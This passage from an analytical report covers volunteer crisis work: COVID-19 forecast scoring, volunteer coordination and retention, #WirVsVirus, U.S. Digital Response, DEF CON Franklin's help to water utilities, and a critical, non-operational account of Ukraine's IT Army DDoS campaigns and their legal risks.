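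Good results over a few months may not last, either. *Historical Performance* (2020), an evaluation on Gu's website, found that each week's top three models for state forecasts nearly always came from the same group of five. One of the five was from the University of California, Los Angeles. Over the hub's full 79 weeks, that model's error was 37 percent higher than the baseline's, and its 95 percent intervals contained only 31 percent of outcomes. The two evaluations used different measures, which may explain part of the drop, but someone choosing a model in autumn 2020 could easily have chosen this one.

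How accurate an outside model appears also depends on which model it is compared with. People usually compare Gu's forecasts with IHME's from April 2020, which other epidemiologists were already attacking as flawed and misleading, according to KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*. Modellers can also choose the test that suits them. Mehta and Hong (2023) report that their model outperformed the others in the hub on national data. National results are a weaker test, according to Gu's evaluation, because there is only one national forecast a week, compared with 51 for the states and the District of Columbia.

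Capocci contrasts Gu with Alberto Gerli, an Italian expert in street lighting and the card game bridge. Gerli's models were often wrong, but regional politicians liked his optimistic forecasts, and he too was appointed to an official committee. Without public scoring, a health minister would have had trouble judging which man's forecasts were more accurate.

The hub's results show at most that some outsiders could match or beat specialists at predicting reported deaths a few weeks ahead. This task suited outsiders because it was narrow and statistical, with public data and quick feedback. It did not test whether they understood the disease as well as specialists did.

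### Covid Act Now's projections

Covid Act Now, a non-profit with founders from the technology industry, began publishing projections for all 50 states on 20 March 2020. Government officials across the country used charts of projections like these to show what might happen with and without strong restrictions, according to Carter (2020), in *States’ COVID-19 responses based on faulty data?*, an article from a conservative think tank in Oklahoma. Carter pointed out that Oklahoma had had 59 hospitalisations by then, while Covid Act Now projected 79,717.

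Growing from 59 to 79,717 takes fewer than 11 doublings, or about a month if the number doubles every three days, so a low count early in an epidemic is weak evidence against a high projection. A better objection is that the doubling would slow once people grew frightened and stayed at home, whatever the state ordered. Covid Act Now's website carried major caveats, but a chart is easy to show at a press conference without them.

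The Federalist (2020), a conservative magazine, quoted a critic who said that Covid Act Now's projections came entirely from Imperial College's work, which other scientists were disputing. To the extent that this was true, Covid Act Now had made an expert model easier for governors to use but had not given them a second opinion, since websites that copy a model's assumptions also copy any errors in them.

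Nobody could settle the argument by checking what happened, because people everywhere changed their behaviour and the scenario without restrictions, shown by the most alarming lines on the charts, never occurred. Covid Act Now later sent forecasts to the hub, where anyone could score them, but its model was not among the 28 that qualified for Cramer and colleagues' evaluation.

### Lending modellers to official teams

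In Britain, the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, asked volunteers to help the official modellers instead of competing with them. Its Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP) initiative supported the teams behind SPI-M, the modelling group that reported to the government's scientific advisers. A survey that opened on 28 March 2020 drew about 1,800 responses in six days, half of them from groups, according to *Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP) initiative* (2020), an EPCC article by RAMP's project manager. EPCC is the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre.

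Mike Cates, who chaired RAMP's steering group, said in EPCC's *RAMP* (2022) that volunteers contributed more than 15 person-years directly to SPI-M's teams and even more to independent models. If all 15 person-years fell within the official volunteer phase, from April to July 2020, they would equal about 45 people working full time. That is a lot for a few overworked teams, but little compared with the 1,800 offers of help, many of which came from whole groups. The official modellers probably could not have taken on many more volunteers, since they would have had to explain their models and check the results.

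RAMP also set up a group to review new research quickly, which addressed the shortage of checking more directly. Members of SPI-M later vouched for its value at public events, according to UKRI's *RAMP Continuity Network*, the record of a grant that kept parts of RAMP going. The record also says that nobody can isolate RAMP's effect on policy, because the Royal Society merged several strands of work into its advice. RAMP's benefits are therefore much harder to measure than Gu's, though they may have been larger.

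### Repairing CovidSim

Imperial College's simulation, CovidSim, helped persuade British politicians to order a lockdown in March 2020, but the team did not release its code until outside programmers, including a team from the code-hosting company GitHub, had helped clean it up. John Carmack, a well-known video-game programmer who also helped a little, wrote that the code had been a single 15,000-line file that people had worked on for a decade. The forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model* preserves his posts.

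After the coronavirus simulation's code was published, other software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", Chawla reported in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*. Some critics concluded that the government had shut the country down because of a faulty program.

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, then ran the cleaned-up program and compared its output with Imperial's March report. Most of the numbers differed by less than 5 percent, according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. Eglen averaged ten runs, while the report used one, and his population files were slightly different. The programmers had also changed the code so that the same inputs always gave the same output.

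Eglen's check counters the accusation that bugs had produced the results, because the cleaned-up program would have given very different numbers if the faults that the programmers removed had mattered much. But a mistake that survived the clean-up would appear in both sets of results. The University of Cambridge made clear that Eglen did not review the epidemiology. Programmers can make a model readable and repeatable without knowing how a virus spreads, but they need that knowledge to judge its assumptions. The Illinois model failed because of an assumption about students, which better code would not have fixed.

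### The hub's method in 2025 and 2026

The original COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped accepting forecasts on 1 May 2024. By then, other groups had used its structure to collect forecasts in the European Union and the United Kingdom, and its scoring methods are still widely used. *EpiFlow* (2026), which uses traces of disease in wastewater to improve forecasts, describes the weighted interval score as the de facto standard. It also follows the hub in comparing each model with a baseline and counting how often the model's intervals contain the outcome. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (November 2026) scores epidemic forecasts with the same 11 intervals as the hub and reports the 80 percent interval separately.

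However, researchers can use the weighted interval score without the hub's other safeguards. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) applies it retrospectively to 2022–2024. A retrospective study is an easy way to compare methods, but readers have to trust that nobody adjusted a model after seeing the outcomes. The hub's deadlines and time-stamps let outside forecasters prove that they made no such adjustments.

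## Dividing the work, keeping people and handing over

Dozens of teams could forecast the same deaths without wasting effort, because the Forecast Hub combined their predictions into a more accurate one. Most volunteer work gains much less from overlap. If ten people phone the same pharmacy, nine of them learn nothing new and the pharmacist has less time for patients.

Suppose 100 volunteers each pick one of 100 tasks at random, without seeing what the others have picked. The chance that one volunteer misses a particular task is 0.99, so the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. On average, about 63 tasks get at least one person and 37 get nobody. An organiser who gives each volunteer a different task from a list covers all 100. With *n* tasks and *m* volunteers picking at random:

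expected tasks covered = *n* × [1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ᵐ]

Recruiting more people is an inefficient way to close the gap. If volunteers pick tasks at random, 200 of them cover about 87 of the 100 tasks, and it takes about 460 to cover 99. Real volunteers may do worse, because they tend to like the same tasks. If half of the original 100 volunteers choose among the ten most appealing tasks and the rest choose among the other 90, they cover only about 48.

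An assigned list works only if people finish the tasks they take. If 30 of the 100 volunteers quit without telling anyone, 30 tasks remain undone, and the organiser may not notice because every task has a name beside it. If volunteers picked tasks at random instead, the same losses would leave about 49 undone. A deadline on each claim helps because unfinished tasks can then go back on the list.

### Choosing a structure

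Organisers face four main choices about how to divide the work, and each option tends to fail in its own way.

| Option | What speaks for it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up | People start at once, and some bring skills nobody thought to ask for | Several groups build the same thing |
| Matching people to requests | Somebody wants the result before work begins | Idle recruits who never hear back |
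| One coordinator | Consistent decisions and little duplication | Volunteers wait for answers, and work stops when the coordinator sleeps |
| Many small teams | Quick decisions, and one team's failure does not stop the others | Abandoned projects and incompatible formats |
| Chat channel | Newcomers get help and company | The same questions every day, and requests that scroll out of sight |
| Task queue | Everyone can see who has which task | Old claims that nobody is working on |
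| Volunteer core | Costs little and can start immediately | Coordinators burn out and take their knowledge with them |
| Paid core | Someone is on duty every day | Raising money takes up the time meant for the crisis |

One reason to use small teams is that fewer pairs of people might need to talk to each other. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 people. Ten teams of ten have 450 pairs inside the teams and 45 among the team leaders, or 495 in all. The effort of communicating is also one reason for Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

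Organisers can combine a chat channel with a queue, as the COVID Tracking Project did when its shift leads answered questions on Slack while volunteers worked through a spreadsheet. Chat alone is probably enough for ten people who know one another, but with hundreds of strangers, someone has to copy each request out of the chat and assign it to a specific person.

### The #WirVsVirus hackathon

Germany's #WirVsVirus ("we versus virus"), a hackathon where teams built prototypes to a short deadline, combined open sign-up with many small teams. On Sunday 15 March 2020, a tweet about a similar event in Estonia spread widely, and three women active in civic technology met on Skype to discuss holding one in Germany. According to Mair and Gegenhuber's *Open Social Innovation* (2021), they had the support of seven organisations and the federal government within days. The event began that Friday.

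KfW Stiftung's *WirVSVirus Implementation Programme* lists 42,968 registrations. According to Sifted's *Hackathons take aim at coronavirus* (2020), the organisers invited everyone who had registered to one Slack workspace, but it broke down and about 20,000 people could not get in. The organisers broadcast on YouTube and Twitter instead and got Slack working overnight.

According to *Crisis Volunteering Nerds* (Haesler, Schmid and Reuter, 2020), 28,361 people took part and produced 1,498 projects. Participants could choose from an online table of more than 1,900 challenges that citizens and ministries had submitted, but nobody assigned the work. There were 103 projects to help local firms, 96 on tracking the virus and 62 on matching people with groceries, but only seven on border control. The 62 grocery projects were not all the same, and several attempts can be worthwhile when nobody knows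 which approach will work, but each project that continued past the weekend needed its own users, servers and partners.

The organisers also had to find the good projects quickly. They recruited a panel of 730 people and had five of them look at each entry, so each member saw about ten. A jury of 48 then chose 20 winners from a shortlist of 197. This was a sensible way to review so many entries quickly, although nobody can tell whether a prototype will work from a few minutes with a video and a description.

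A six-month support programme followed the event, with mentors, weekly calls and help from companies. It included a task queue. Teams that needed help wrote a request describing the task and its size, and the organisers looked for a company to take it on, as Gegenhuber, Mair and colleagues explain in *Moving from sprint to marathon*.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects from the weekend | 1,498 |
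| Applications to the support programme | About 400 |
| Teams accepted | 130 |
| Teams with a federal grant of up to €47,500 | 34 |
| Solutions shown at the closing event, 1 October 2020 | 66 |

The last figure is about half the number of teams accepted, but some of those teams had formed outside the hackathon. Showing a solution at an event also does not mean that anyone uses it. Money was scarce too. Four of 11 #WirVsVirus teams that tried crowdfunding had reached their target when Mair, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2021) published *Open Social Innovation*, a year-long follow-up in German.

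Haesler and colleagues measured how long projects survived by checking when their code was last changed. Of the 501 projects they found with publicly accessible code, 278 were still active after the event, 86 after one month, 54 after two and 13 after three.

The three-month figure is probably too low. Haesler and colleagues collected their data on 28 June, six days after the three-month mark, so a team that had last updated its code on 20 June counted as inactive. The two-month figure, about 11 percent, is a fairer estimate because teams had five weeks to update their code. But it still misses teams that had finished their code or moved it elsewhere, and about 1,000 projects had no accessible code to check.

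It is also hard to tell how much the support programme helped, because the organisers chose teams that looked promising, and many of those might have survived without it.

### How U.S. Digital Response matched people to requests

U.S. Digital Response, which also started in March 2020, lent volunteers to governments that asked for help. Its founders, who had experience in government technology, found more than 2,000 volunteers in three weeks, according to GovCIO Media's *How a Volunteer Group is Helping Government Digital Services*. In an early project, it helped Louisiana's health department connect short-staffed health facilities with qualified people who were out of work.

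U.S. Digital Response's *Five years of impact* reports over 10,000 volunteers by early 2025, of whom more than 1,500 had worked directly on projects. They had completed nearly 600 projects with more than 550 government partners. Roughly 85 percent of those who signed up had therefore never been placed on a project.

A large pool of volunteers makes it easier to find someone specific, such as a Spanish-speaking designer who is free next week. But a volunteer who hears nothing for months might have been useful elsewhere. Organisers can at least tell people how likely they are to be placed, or stop taking names once they have enough.

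In *It's annual report season, and we skipped the victory lap this year*, a letter for the organisation's sixth anniversary, chief executive Walha reported nearly 700 projects and volunteer work equivalent to 121 full-time employees since 2020. Walha also reported that 96 percent of government partners would work with the organisation again and that nearly half already had. These are the organisation's own figures, and some completed projects may no longer be in use.

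The 700 projects can't fairly be compared with the 66 solutions from #WirVsVirus, because the German teams started with untested ideas and had much less time. But matching avoided a problem that held back many of those teams, because a government that has asked for a tool is much more likely to use it than one that first hears of it when the prototype is finished.

U.S. Digital Response now looks more like a rostered reserve with a permanent staff than a surge. Its *Celebrating 10,000 Handraisers* reports that it had more than 30 full-time staff after four and a half years, and its *Modernizing government services that help communities thrive* reports nearly 15,000 registered volunteers. It now runs a membership scheme that supplies software to election offices, and it is trying out workshops, short consulting jobs and ways to recover its costs.

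Many partners rated their own digital capacity at three out of five, which Walha describes as enough to launch something but not to sustain it.

### Why volunteers leave

Mair and colleagues followed #WirVsVirus for almost a year through more than 200 interviews and about 650 hours of observation. They found that losing members after the hackathon weekend was the teams' biggest internal difficulty early on, and that programmers were especially hard to replace. Many people had joined because the lockdown or shorter working hours had given them free time, and they went back to their jobs and ordinary lives as restrictions eased.

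In many of the teams that lasted for months, members had cut their paid hours or had an employer who supported the project. Mair and colleagues concluded that mostly privileged people could afford to continue, which made the group less diverse. Those who stayed were not necessarily the most useful. The organisers paid about 30 people €2,000 a month for three months, which helped only those few.

Even when the number of volunteers stays constant, replacing those who leave can take a lot of work. If an effort has 100 volunteers and a tenth leave each week, about 28 of the original group remain after 12 weeks. Keeping the total at 100 takes ten recruits a week, and if each one needs four hours of an experienced volunteer's time, training takes 40 hours a week. As the experienced group shrinks, each of its members has to do more of the training.

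Interest also rises and falls with the crisis. In the summer of 2020, when infections were low, public bodies lost interest in working with the German teams. Some teams paused their projects and revived them when cases rose in the autumn, so an inactive project hasn't always been abandoned. Volunteers can also drop out during a long crisis, and the IT Army of Ukraine lost participants as the war continued.

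Burnout is harder to measure than drop-out, because an exhausted volunteer may keep working and make more mistakes. Mair and colleagues describe the extra strain on people who volunteered alongside a job, and one team complained that many of its members had worked unpaid for three months. Volunteers also became exhausted at Mission 4636 and the COVID Tracking Project. But these accounts come from participants and can't show how common burnout was or which remedies worked.

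Weekly video calls kept some German teams going. Between 100 and 400 people attended each one, and many valued the routine and companionship. Other teams found that the calls took too much time. Meetings are probably best left optional, with essential decisions written down for anyone who misses them.

Small, occasional jobs may be easier to sustain. Jake Braun, who founded the water-security programme DEF CON Franklin, told Cybersecurity Dive that he was shocked to still have volunteers after two years. The volunteers worked with particular utilities and could see what their advice had changed. However, the programme had picked just a few of its many applicants, so they were probably more committed than most volunteers.

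### Finding someone to take over

If people still need a project when its volunteers run out of free time, the project needs a way to continue. A team can give its product to a public body, run it under a contract, join up with an established charity or carry on alone. Mair and colleagues found #WirVsVirus teams trying all of these.

Giving a product away can be the quickest way to get it into use, but it can leave maintenance unsettled. The UDO team built a chatbot that helped firms apply for state wage support when they shortened working hours. Germany's Federal Employment Agency added it to its website without a formal contract, which made it available quickly but left it unclear who would keep it running. The team behind IMIS, a reporting system for infections, tested it in the state of Saarland, then adapted it to fit SORMAS, software that a publicly funded research institute had developed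 for health offices. This gave IMIS a permanent owner, though the team had to adapt to the institute's way of working.

The makers of Quarano, a tool for recording infections and contacts, signed a one-year agreement with Mannheim's health office. They kept more control but had to guarantee the service. Many volunteer teams can't do that, because a health office needs software fixed during working hours, when the volunteers are at their own jobs. Existing government suppliers could also see the newcomers as competitors. Most of the grants available to the teams paid for early development, with little for later years.

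Sometimes a team should simply stop. FastBorderCrossing built a tool for coping with closed borders, and nobody needed it once the borders reopened. The COVID Tracking Project closed once federal data could largely replace its own.

A handover also involves work that few people volunteer for, such as writing instructions, transferring passwords, settling who may hold personal data and finding money for the servers. This work is much easier while the people who built the system are still around. One useful test is to let the new owner's staff run the system for two weeks while the volunteers only watch. The handover isn't finished if the staff keep having to ask for help.

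### DEF CON Franklin

The DEF CON hacker conference launched DEF CON Franklin in late 2024 with the National Rural Water Association, a trade group, and the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. The programme set out to recruit volunteers to help small American water utilities protect themselves from cyberattacks. So many people responded that the programme closed its sign-up website after collecting 350 names, according to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*. It then matched volunteers to utilities by skill and availability, according to the Harris School's *First Water Utilities Take Volunteer Cyber Help*.

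By 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the program had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states and was still working with six of them. The volunteers changed default passwords, turned on multifactor authentication (which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password), mapped networks and wrote plans for responding to an attack. Almost none of the utilities already had such a plan. Most visits were meant to be short, and utilities could phone afterwards with questions, so not all of the 15 projects that were no longer active were failures.

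Some utilities dropped out because they had more urgent problems, such as lead pipes. In Wilder, Idaho, the superintendent of public works helps run the town with two or three people and has to keep water flowing to 1,500 residents. She praised her volunteer highly and passed on what she learned to neighbouring towns, but someone in her position has little time for security, however good the advice is.

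Franklin's organisers found that most security companies' free offers were useless to small utilities because they required an expensive device or a consultant to interpret the data. Braun called them "free like a puppy". Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate pilot and recommends hands-on help.

In August 2026 the organisers changed the model, announcing that they would pay security firms to protect utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, at no charge to the utilities (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). Five firms are taking part at first. Most install software that monitors a utility's network and warns its staff of a possible attack. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask for a Franklin volunteer.

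Braun's explanation was that there are too many utilities for volunteers to reach. Utilities of that size make up more than 90 percent of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems, or at least 45,000. At one new utility a day, volunteers would need more than 120 years to visit them all. A paid firm can also watch a network every night, which volunteers who visit occasionally can't do.

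The new model still depends on volunteers, who will connect the utilities to the monitoring services and help with repairs. Braun told Channel Dive that connecting them was one of the most expensive parts. Repairs could also become a bottleneck, because if 10,000 utilities each needed one day of help a year, the 350 people on the original list would each have to give about 29 days.

Money also limits the programme, which relies on grants and got its initial funding from Craig Newmark, founder of Craigslist. The organisers want to add tens of thousands of utilities. "Eventually, the federal government has to step in and pay for this," Braun said. He wants Congress to increase the money it already gives the National Rural Water Association, and warned that the plan would fail otherwise. He is asking for funds for his own programme, but it is hard to see how private donations could cover that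 many utilities indefinitely.

### When a stopgap works too well

Volunteers who do a government's job well may give it a reason to delay doing the job itself. Politicians tend to spend money on fixing failures that voters notice. If volunteers prevent those failures, officials feel less pressure and can point to the volunteers when asked what they are doing. UDO shows how convenient this can be for an agency, which had a working chatbot on its website without signing a contract.

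But refusing to help in order to put pressure on Congress would harm the residents of places like Wilder, and Congress might still not act. Tens of thousands of small utilities never had a Franklin volunteer, and the federal government still did not protect them all. It was scaling back its support for critical infrastructure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Volunteers can also make it harder for a government to do nothing. Utilities could use Franklin's study of free offers to explain why they had turned down help, and the COVID Tracking Project exposed gaps in official data.

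Franklin covered only 21 utilities, far too few to take much pressure off anyone. The objection will be more serious if grants extend protection to 20,000, because Congress could easily mistake a temporary arrangement for a permanent one. The organisers could publish how many utilities remain unprotected, what it would cost to cover them and when the grants run out. They could also set a date for withdrawing, but thousands of utilities might depend on the service by then, and officials would take the date seriously only if they believed the organisers would keep to it.

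## Directing a volunteer cyber force in a war

DEF CON Franklin's volunteers work on systems whose owners have invited them in, but in February 2022 the Ukrainian government asked volunteers to attack computer systems in Russia. Joining in took far less skill than securing a water utility, so it was easier to recruit thousands of strangers than to decide whom they should attack on Ukraine's behalf.

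### Fedorov's call

When Russian forces invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Ukrainian officials had talked for years about a volunteer cyber force, partly because Estonia had a successful one that worked purely on defence. But they had no proven plan and no military cyber command. In *The IT Army of Ukraine* (Center for Security Studies, 2022), Stefan Soesanto, a researcher at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, reconstructs what happened next, largely from public posts on the messaging app Telegram.

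Within two days of the invasion, Yegor Aushev, who had co-founded several Ukrainian technology companies, proposed a volunteer cyber army to Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister of digital transformation. Fedorov announced the IT Army of Ukraine on the morning of 26 February, but misspelled the address of the Telegram channel where volunteers would find their tasks. He asked for developers and security specialists, but also for designers, copywriters and marketers, and promised tasks for everyone.

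That afternoon, before Fedorov had repeated his appeal in English, the channel's administrators posted the first task, a list of 31 Russian banks, businesses and government websites to attack by any means. Copywriters could do little with such a list, and Soesanto thinks that many of them ended up in StandForUkraine, a separate group of about 1,300 people who worked on publicity.

A spokesman who goes by "Ted" joined in the early days. He recalled in The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks* (2024) that "nobody really knew why it was created". At first he hardly slept, because somebody had to watch the chat around the clock. Then friends of friends and people connected with Fedorov's ministry joined, so the administrators could work in shifts, Euromaidan Press reports.

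Nobody, including the IT Army, knows how large the force was. Journalists often gave its size as about 307,000, the number of subscribers its channel reached in late March 2022, but people could subscribe with one tap and never take part. Soesanto, for example, joined hundreds of channels and chats for his research without attacking anyone. The IT Army's official chat, where volunteers helped one another with technical problems, had only about 3,200 members in June 2022. Russia's Foreign Ministry claimed that more than 65,000 "sofa hackers" from the United States, Turkey, Georgia and the European Union regularly took part, but it had an interest in making foreign involvement look large.

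### Getting everyone onto the same target

A DDoS attack depends on many volunteers targeting the same website, although such duplication wastes effort in most volunteer work. Volunteers spread across 31 websites may not overload any of them. The administrators first tried to concentrate the volunteers by publicly posting lists of targets.

Other volunteer groups copied the lists, but they took up some entries faster than others. On 18 March 2022 the administrators listed a Chechen government newspaper, and another group reposted the details three minutes later. The administrators had listed a network of more than 10,000 Russian pharmacies on 14 March, but few groups took that up until 22 March, when a student group added more details and set a time.

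Volunteers also suggested targets. In early April one of them argued three times for EGAIS, the state system Russia uses to certify and tax every bottle of alcohol, and the administrators made it a priority on 2 May. Volunteers disagreed about QIWI, a payment service. Some attacked it on their own, while another objected that people needed some way to send money from Russia to Ukraine. On 29 March the administrators suddenly told everyone to attack it.

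Russian companies could also read the target lists and used them to prepare their defences, so the administrators stopped publishing targets in October 2022, as Soesanto explains in *Ukraine's Counter-Hybrid Campaigns in Cyberspace* (2023). The volunteers' software instead fetched its targets from a central list. Some volunteers also rented cloud servers and gave the IT Army the log-in details so that its staff could run the attacks.

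Central control made it very easy to take part. After some early volunteers downloaded malicious programs, the administrators began recommending particular software and later published an installer. A volunteer could leave it running and, according to Kyiv Post, eventually schedule it. This suited people like Artem, a 31-year-old with no military experience, who described his work in The Star's *Ukraine ‘hacktivists’ fighting Russia on digital front* (2024) as fighting on the "digital front".

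But volunteers no longer knew whom they were attacking. They found out afterwards, if at all, from reports that often included screenshots of Russians complaining about an outage. In July 2023 the administrators mentioned only five campaigns, against the traffic police, the railways, a weather service and two telecommunications companies. It is unknown whether there were others that month.

The administrators also got better at timing attacks. They targeted businesses and public bodies on weekdays, entertainment at weekends, university websites during enrolment, and tax services at the end of the filing season. To keep people interested, they published a weekly ranking of the 15 volunteers who had generated the most traffic, but it did not help much. Soesanto names repetitive work as the main reason people left, and the channel had fallen to about 173,000 subscribers by July 2023.

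### The team behind the channel

Few of the channel's subscribers had the skills to break into a system. In his 2022 report, Soesanto inferred that the IT Army also had an in-house team, probably made up of Ukrainian defence and intelligence personnel.

Some of his evidence is circumstantial. He argues that Ukraine's intelligence services would be unlikely to let a civilian ministry run cyberattacks in wartime without coordinating with it, since the two could easily get in each other's way. His better evidence is footage that the IT Army published in April 2022, which shows Russian soldiers at a post office in Belarus sending home what they had allegedly looted in Ukraine. Two months later Ukraine's police and security service used the same footage when they announced that they had identified ten soldiers. Someone had evidently passed material between the IT Army and the state, though that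 does not prove that intelligence officers ran the team.

A later account fits this inference. A Dutch former special-forces soldier, known online as Hactic, told the newspaper De Volkskrant that 25 to 30 "generals" from the Ukrainian secret service and government managed the IT Army and handpicked the hackers below them. By 2023 the in-house team was also recruiting outsiders, and more than 200 people applied within two weeks that March.

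The IT Army consisted of a crowd that anyone could join and a small group that chose its own members. The administrators never discussed the small group's operations in the Telegram channel and announced them only in videos afterwards.

### A burst of interest in early 2022

Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, tested the popular idea that civilian hackers were fighting a significant cyberwar. They used three sets of records covering January to June 2022:

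- About 358,000 reports of defacements, in which an attacker breaks into a website and replaces its page with a message. Defacers submit these to public archives to show off. About 275,000 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and reports they could not validate.
- 1.7 million DDoS attacks, recorded by decoy servers that attackers try to use for bouncing traffic at a victim.
- 441 announcements in the IT Army's channel, with about 58,000 replies.

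They also interviewed two members of defacement teams, one that had attacked Russian websites and one that had attacked Ukrainian ones.

Defacers reacted to the invasion within hours. Russia's share of the world's recorded defacements rose from 0.6 percent on 23 February to 14.5 percent the next day, but that was only 209 defacements, 178 of them by one person. DDoS attacks on Russia rose sharply about a week later and peaked on 6 March, with 1,137 victims. Defacements returned to their usual level after about two weeks, and DDoS attacks fell sharply after about a month. Over the six months, Russia accounted for 1.6 percent of defacements worldwide and 3.6 percent of DDoS victims.

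Few of the defacers seem to have been acting in support of either side. Of the 5,899 defacements of Russian and Ukrainian websites, under 7 percent carried a message supporting one side, and nearly half were for amusement or reputation. These figures include the weeks before the invasion, so the share with supportive messages was probably somewhat higher during the war. One interviewee, who said "I join fast and leave fast", had run out of targets and lost interest after a few days.

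Engagement with the IT Army's channel also declined. The administrators posted 40 announcements on 27 February but fewer than ten a day after the first two weeks. Their first attack instructions, on 9 March, drew 240,000 views. Instructions posted from mid-May to late June drew about a quarter as much engagement.

Vu and colleagues searched their attack records for the IT Army's targets. The administrators had named 3,845 targets, some by website name and others by IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Only 59 of them, or 1.5 percent, appeared among the defacements, and none was defaced on the day the administrators named it. But 707 of the 2,291 IP addresses, or 31 percent, appeared among the victims of DDoS attacks.

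The 31 percent figure could overstate or understate the volunteers' success. It includes attacks on any day after the channel opened, so some of the attackers may never have seen the list. On the busiest day, only 22 victims matched targets that the administrators had named that day. However, the decoy servers recorded only attacks that bounce traffic off other machines. The data would not include volunteers who sent traffic directly from a laptop or a rented server, and so could omit much of what the IT Army did.

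The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They left out leaks of stolen data, which made many headlines but are hard to count. They mainly studied low-level cybercriminals, whose loss of interest is weak evidence about Ukrainian programmers with relatives at the front. Their data also ends before the IT Army hid its targets and made attacks largely automatic. Automation weakens the link between interest and activity, because a program can keep running after its owner has stopped reading the channel. The findings are strong evidence that the first rush of outside interest was brief and did little, but they don't establish what the IT Army achieved later.

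### Claims, outages and military effects

Most figures published on the IT Army's behalf measure activity. Fedorov's ministry reported that the IT Army had attacked about 2,240 targets in its first year, and that the volume of DDoS attacks on Russian websites was 58 percent higher in the first half of 2023 than in 2022. Neither figure shows how many websites went down, for how long, or whether the outages mattered.

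Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that the group claimed the largest DDoS attack in history, against Russian banks in June 2024. The group has also disabled surveillance cameras to help Ukrainian drones, according to its own account in Kyiv Post. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an attack on internet providers in Russian-occupied Ukraine.

The table separates what the group claimed, what others reported, and any effect on Russia's armed forces. The first two rows draw on Soesanto's reports.

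| Attack | Claim | What others reported | Military effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGAIS alcohol system, May 2022 | An outage would block official sales of alcohol | Producers and distributors could not ship for the May holidays, according to the newspaper Vedomosti | None apparent |
| RuTube video platform, May 2022 | The in-house team deleted "dozens of petabytes" and wrecked every system | Offline for almost three days, then apparently restored from backups within the week | None apparent |
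| Russian banks, June 2024 | Largest DDoS attack in history | Small Wars Journal describes crippled banks and disrupted financial networks | None shown |
| Providers in occupied Ukraine | Volunteer hackers drove the largest ones offline | The providers acknowledged it | Possible, if Russian troops used the networks |
| Surveillance cameras | Blinded Russian surveillance during drone strikes | No outside confirmation in Kyiv Post's account | Direct, if true |

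The EGAIS attack caused more trouble than most because the law required alcohol businesses to use that system. By contrast, someone who can't reach a food-delivery website can order from another company or cook. The size of an attack is a poor guide to the harm it does, since a bank may block a record flood of traffic within minutes but be disrupted for a whole day by a smaller one.

The camera attacks would be the IT Army's clearest military contribution, but the only evidence for them is the group's own account. Kyiv Post also reports that F6, a Russian security company, ranked the IT Army as the most active group attacking Russian digital infrastructure. A Russian company's assessment is stronger evidence than the group's own claims, although F6 sells protection and stands to gain if attackers seem dangerous.

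Ted, the group's spokesman, told The Record that the attacks would not win the war, but could wear people down, disrupt business and make Russian companies spend money on defence. The Record adds that the attacks rarely cause long-term disruption.

In *The invisible front*, Lysenko and Gunitsky (2025) give the IT Army more credit. They argue that it contributed to Ukraine's political victory in the Battle of Kyiv, in the opening months of the invasion, by showing Ukrainians and foreign observers that the country could resist. They also think it disrupted Russian capabilities, but they emphasize morale and perception.

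This can be reconciled with the results of Vu and colleagues, who compare the attacks to graffiti and punk, as part of a contest for hearts and minds. Volunteers who lost interest after a few weeks may still have raised morale during those weeks, when Kyiv was under threat. That is hard to show, because Ukrainians could also see their army holding the capital, and it is almost impossible to isolate the effect of some Russian websites going down.

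Public documentation of the IT Army's attacks has decreased since 2022, as other Ukrainian hacktivist groups have formed independently, according to CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine*. In October 2026 a different group, BO Team, claimed to have disabled more than 15,000 devices at SkyNet, an internet provider in St Petersburg. SkyNet acknowledged days of disruption from a DDoS attack but did not confirm the damage to its equipment, Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian internet provider SkyNet reports outages after cyberattack claimed by Ukrainian hackers*.

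### Civilian targets

The IT Army says it aims to cripple Russia's economy and make every resident of Russia tire of the war, not to interfere on the battlefield. Vu and colleagues found that five categories made up 80 percent of its targets: news media, government and public services, finance, IT companies, and logistics, including food delivery.

The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, but lawyers disagree about whether taking a website offline is an "attack". On a narrow view, an attack must injure people or physically damage something, so overloading a bank's website for an afternoon does not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets this law, takes the broader view that disabling a computer or network can be an attack.

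Some of the in-house team's work targeted individual families. In one video, callers posing as Russian security officers told a soldier's relatives that they knew where the family lived. The IT Army also described sending photographs of dead Russian soldiers, identified with facial-recognition software, to their relatives. Many Western news outlets treated this as morally acceptable, and Soesanto doubts they would have if the Islamic State had done the same to American families.

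### Legal risks for volunteers

Volunteers who join from another country may be breaking the law where they live. Launching a DDoS attack can be a federal offence in the United States, and in Estonia it can carry up to three years in prison. Prosecutors in countries friendly to Ukraine may choose not to press charges, but volunteers cannot rely on that. Soesanto found that a company promoting attack software to foreigners, many of them young, had not warned them about the risk. At one Czech university, hundreds of users attacked Russian targets in the week after the invasion.

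Volunteers within Russia's reach risk more. In April 2022 Russia's security service detained a system administrator in occupied Crimea, accusing him of running attacks from his work computer. He faced five years in prison.

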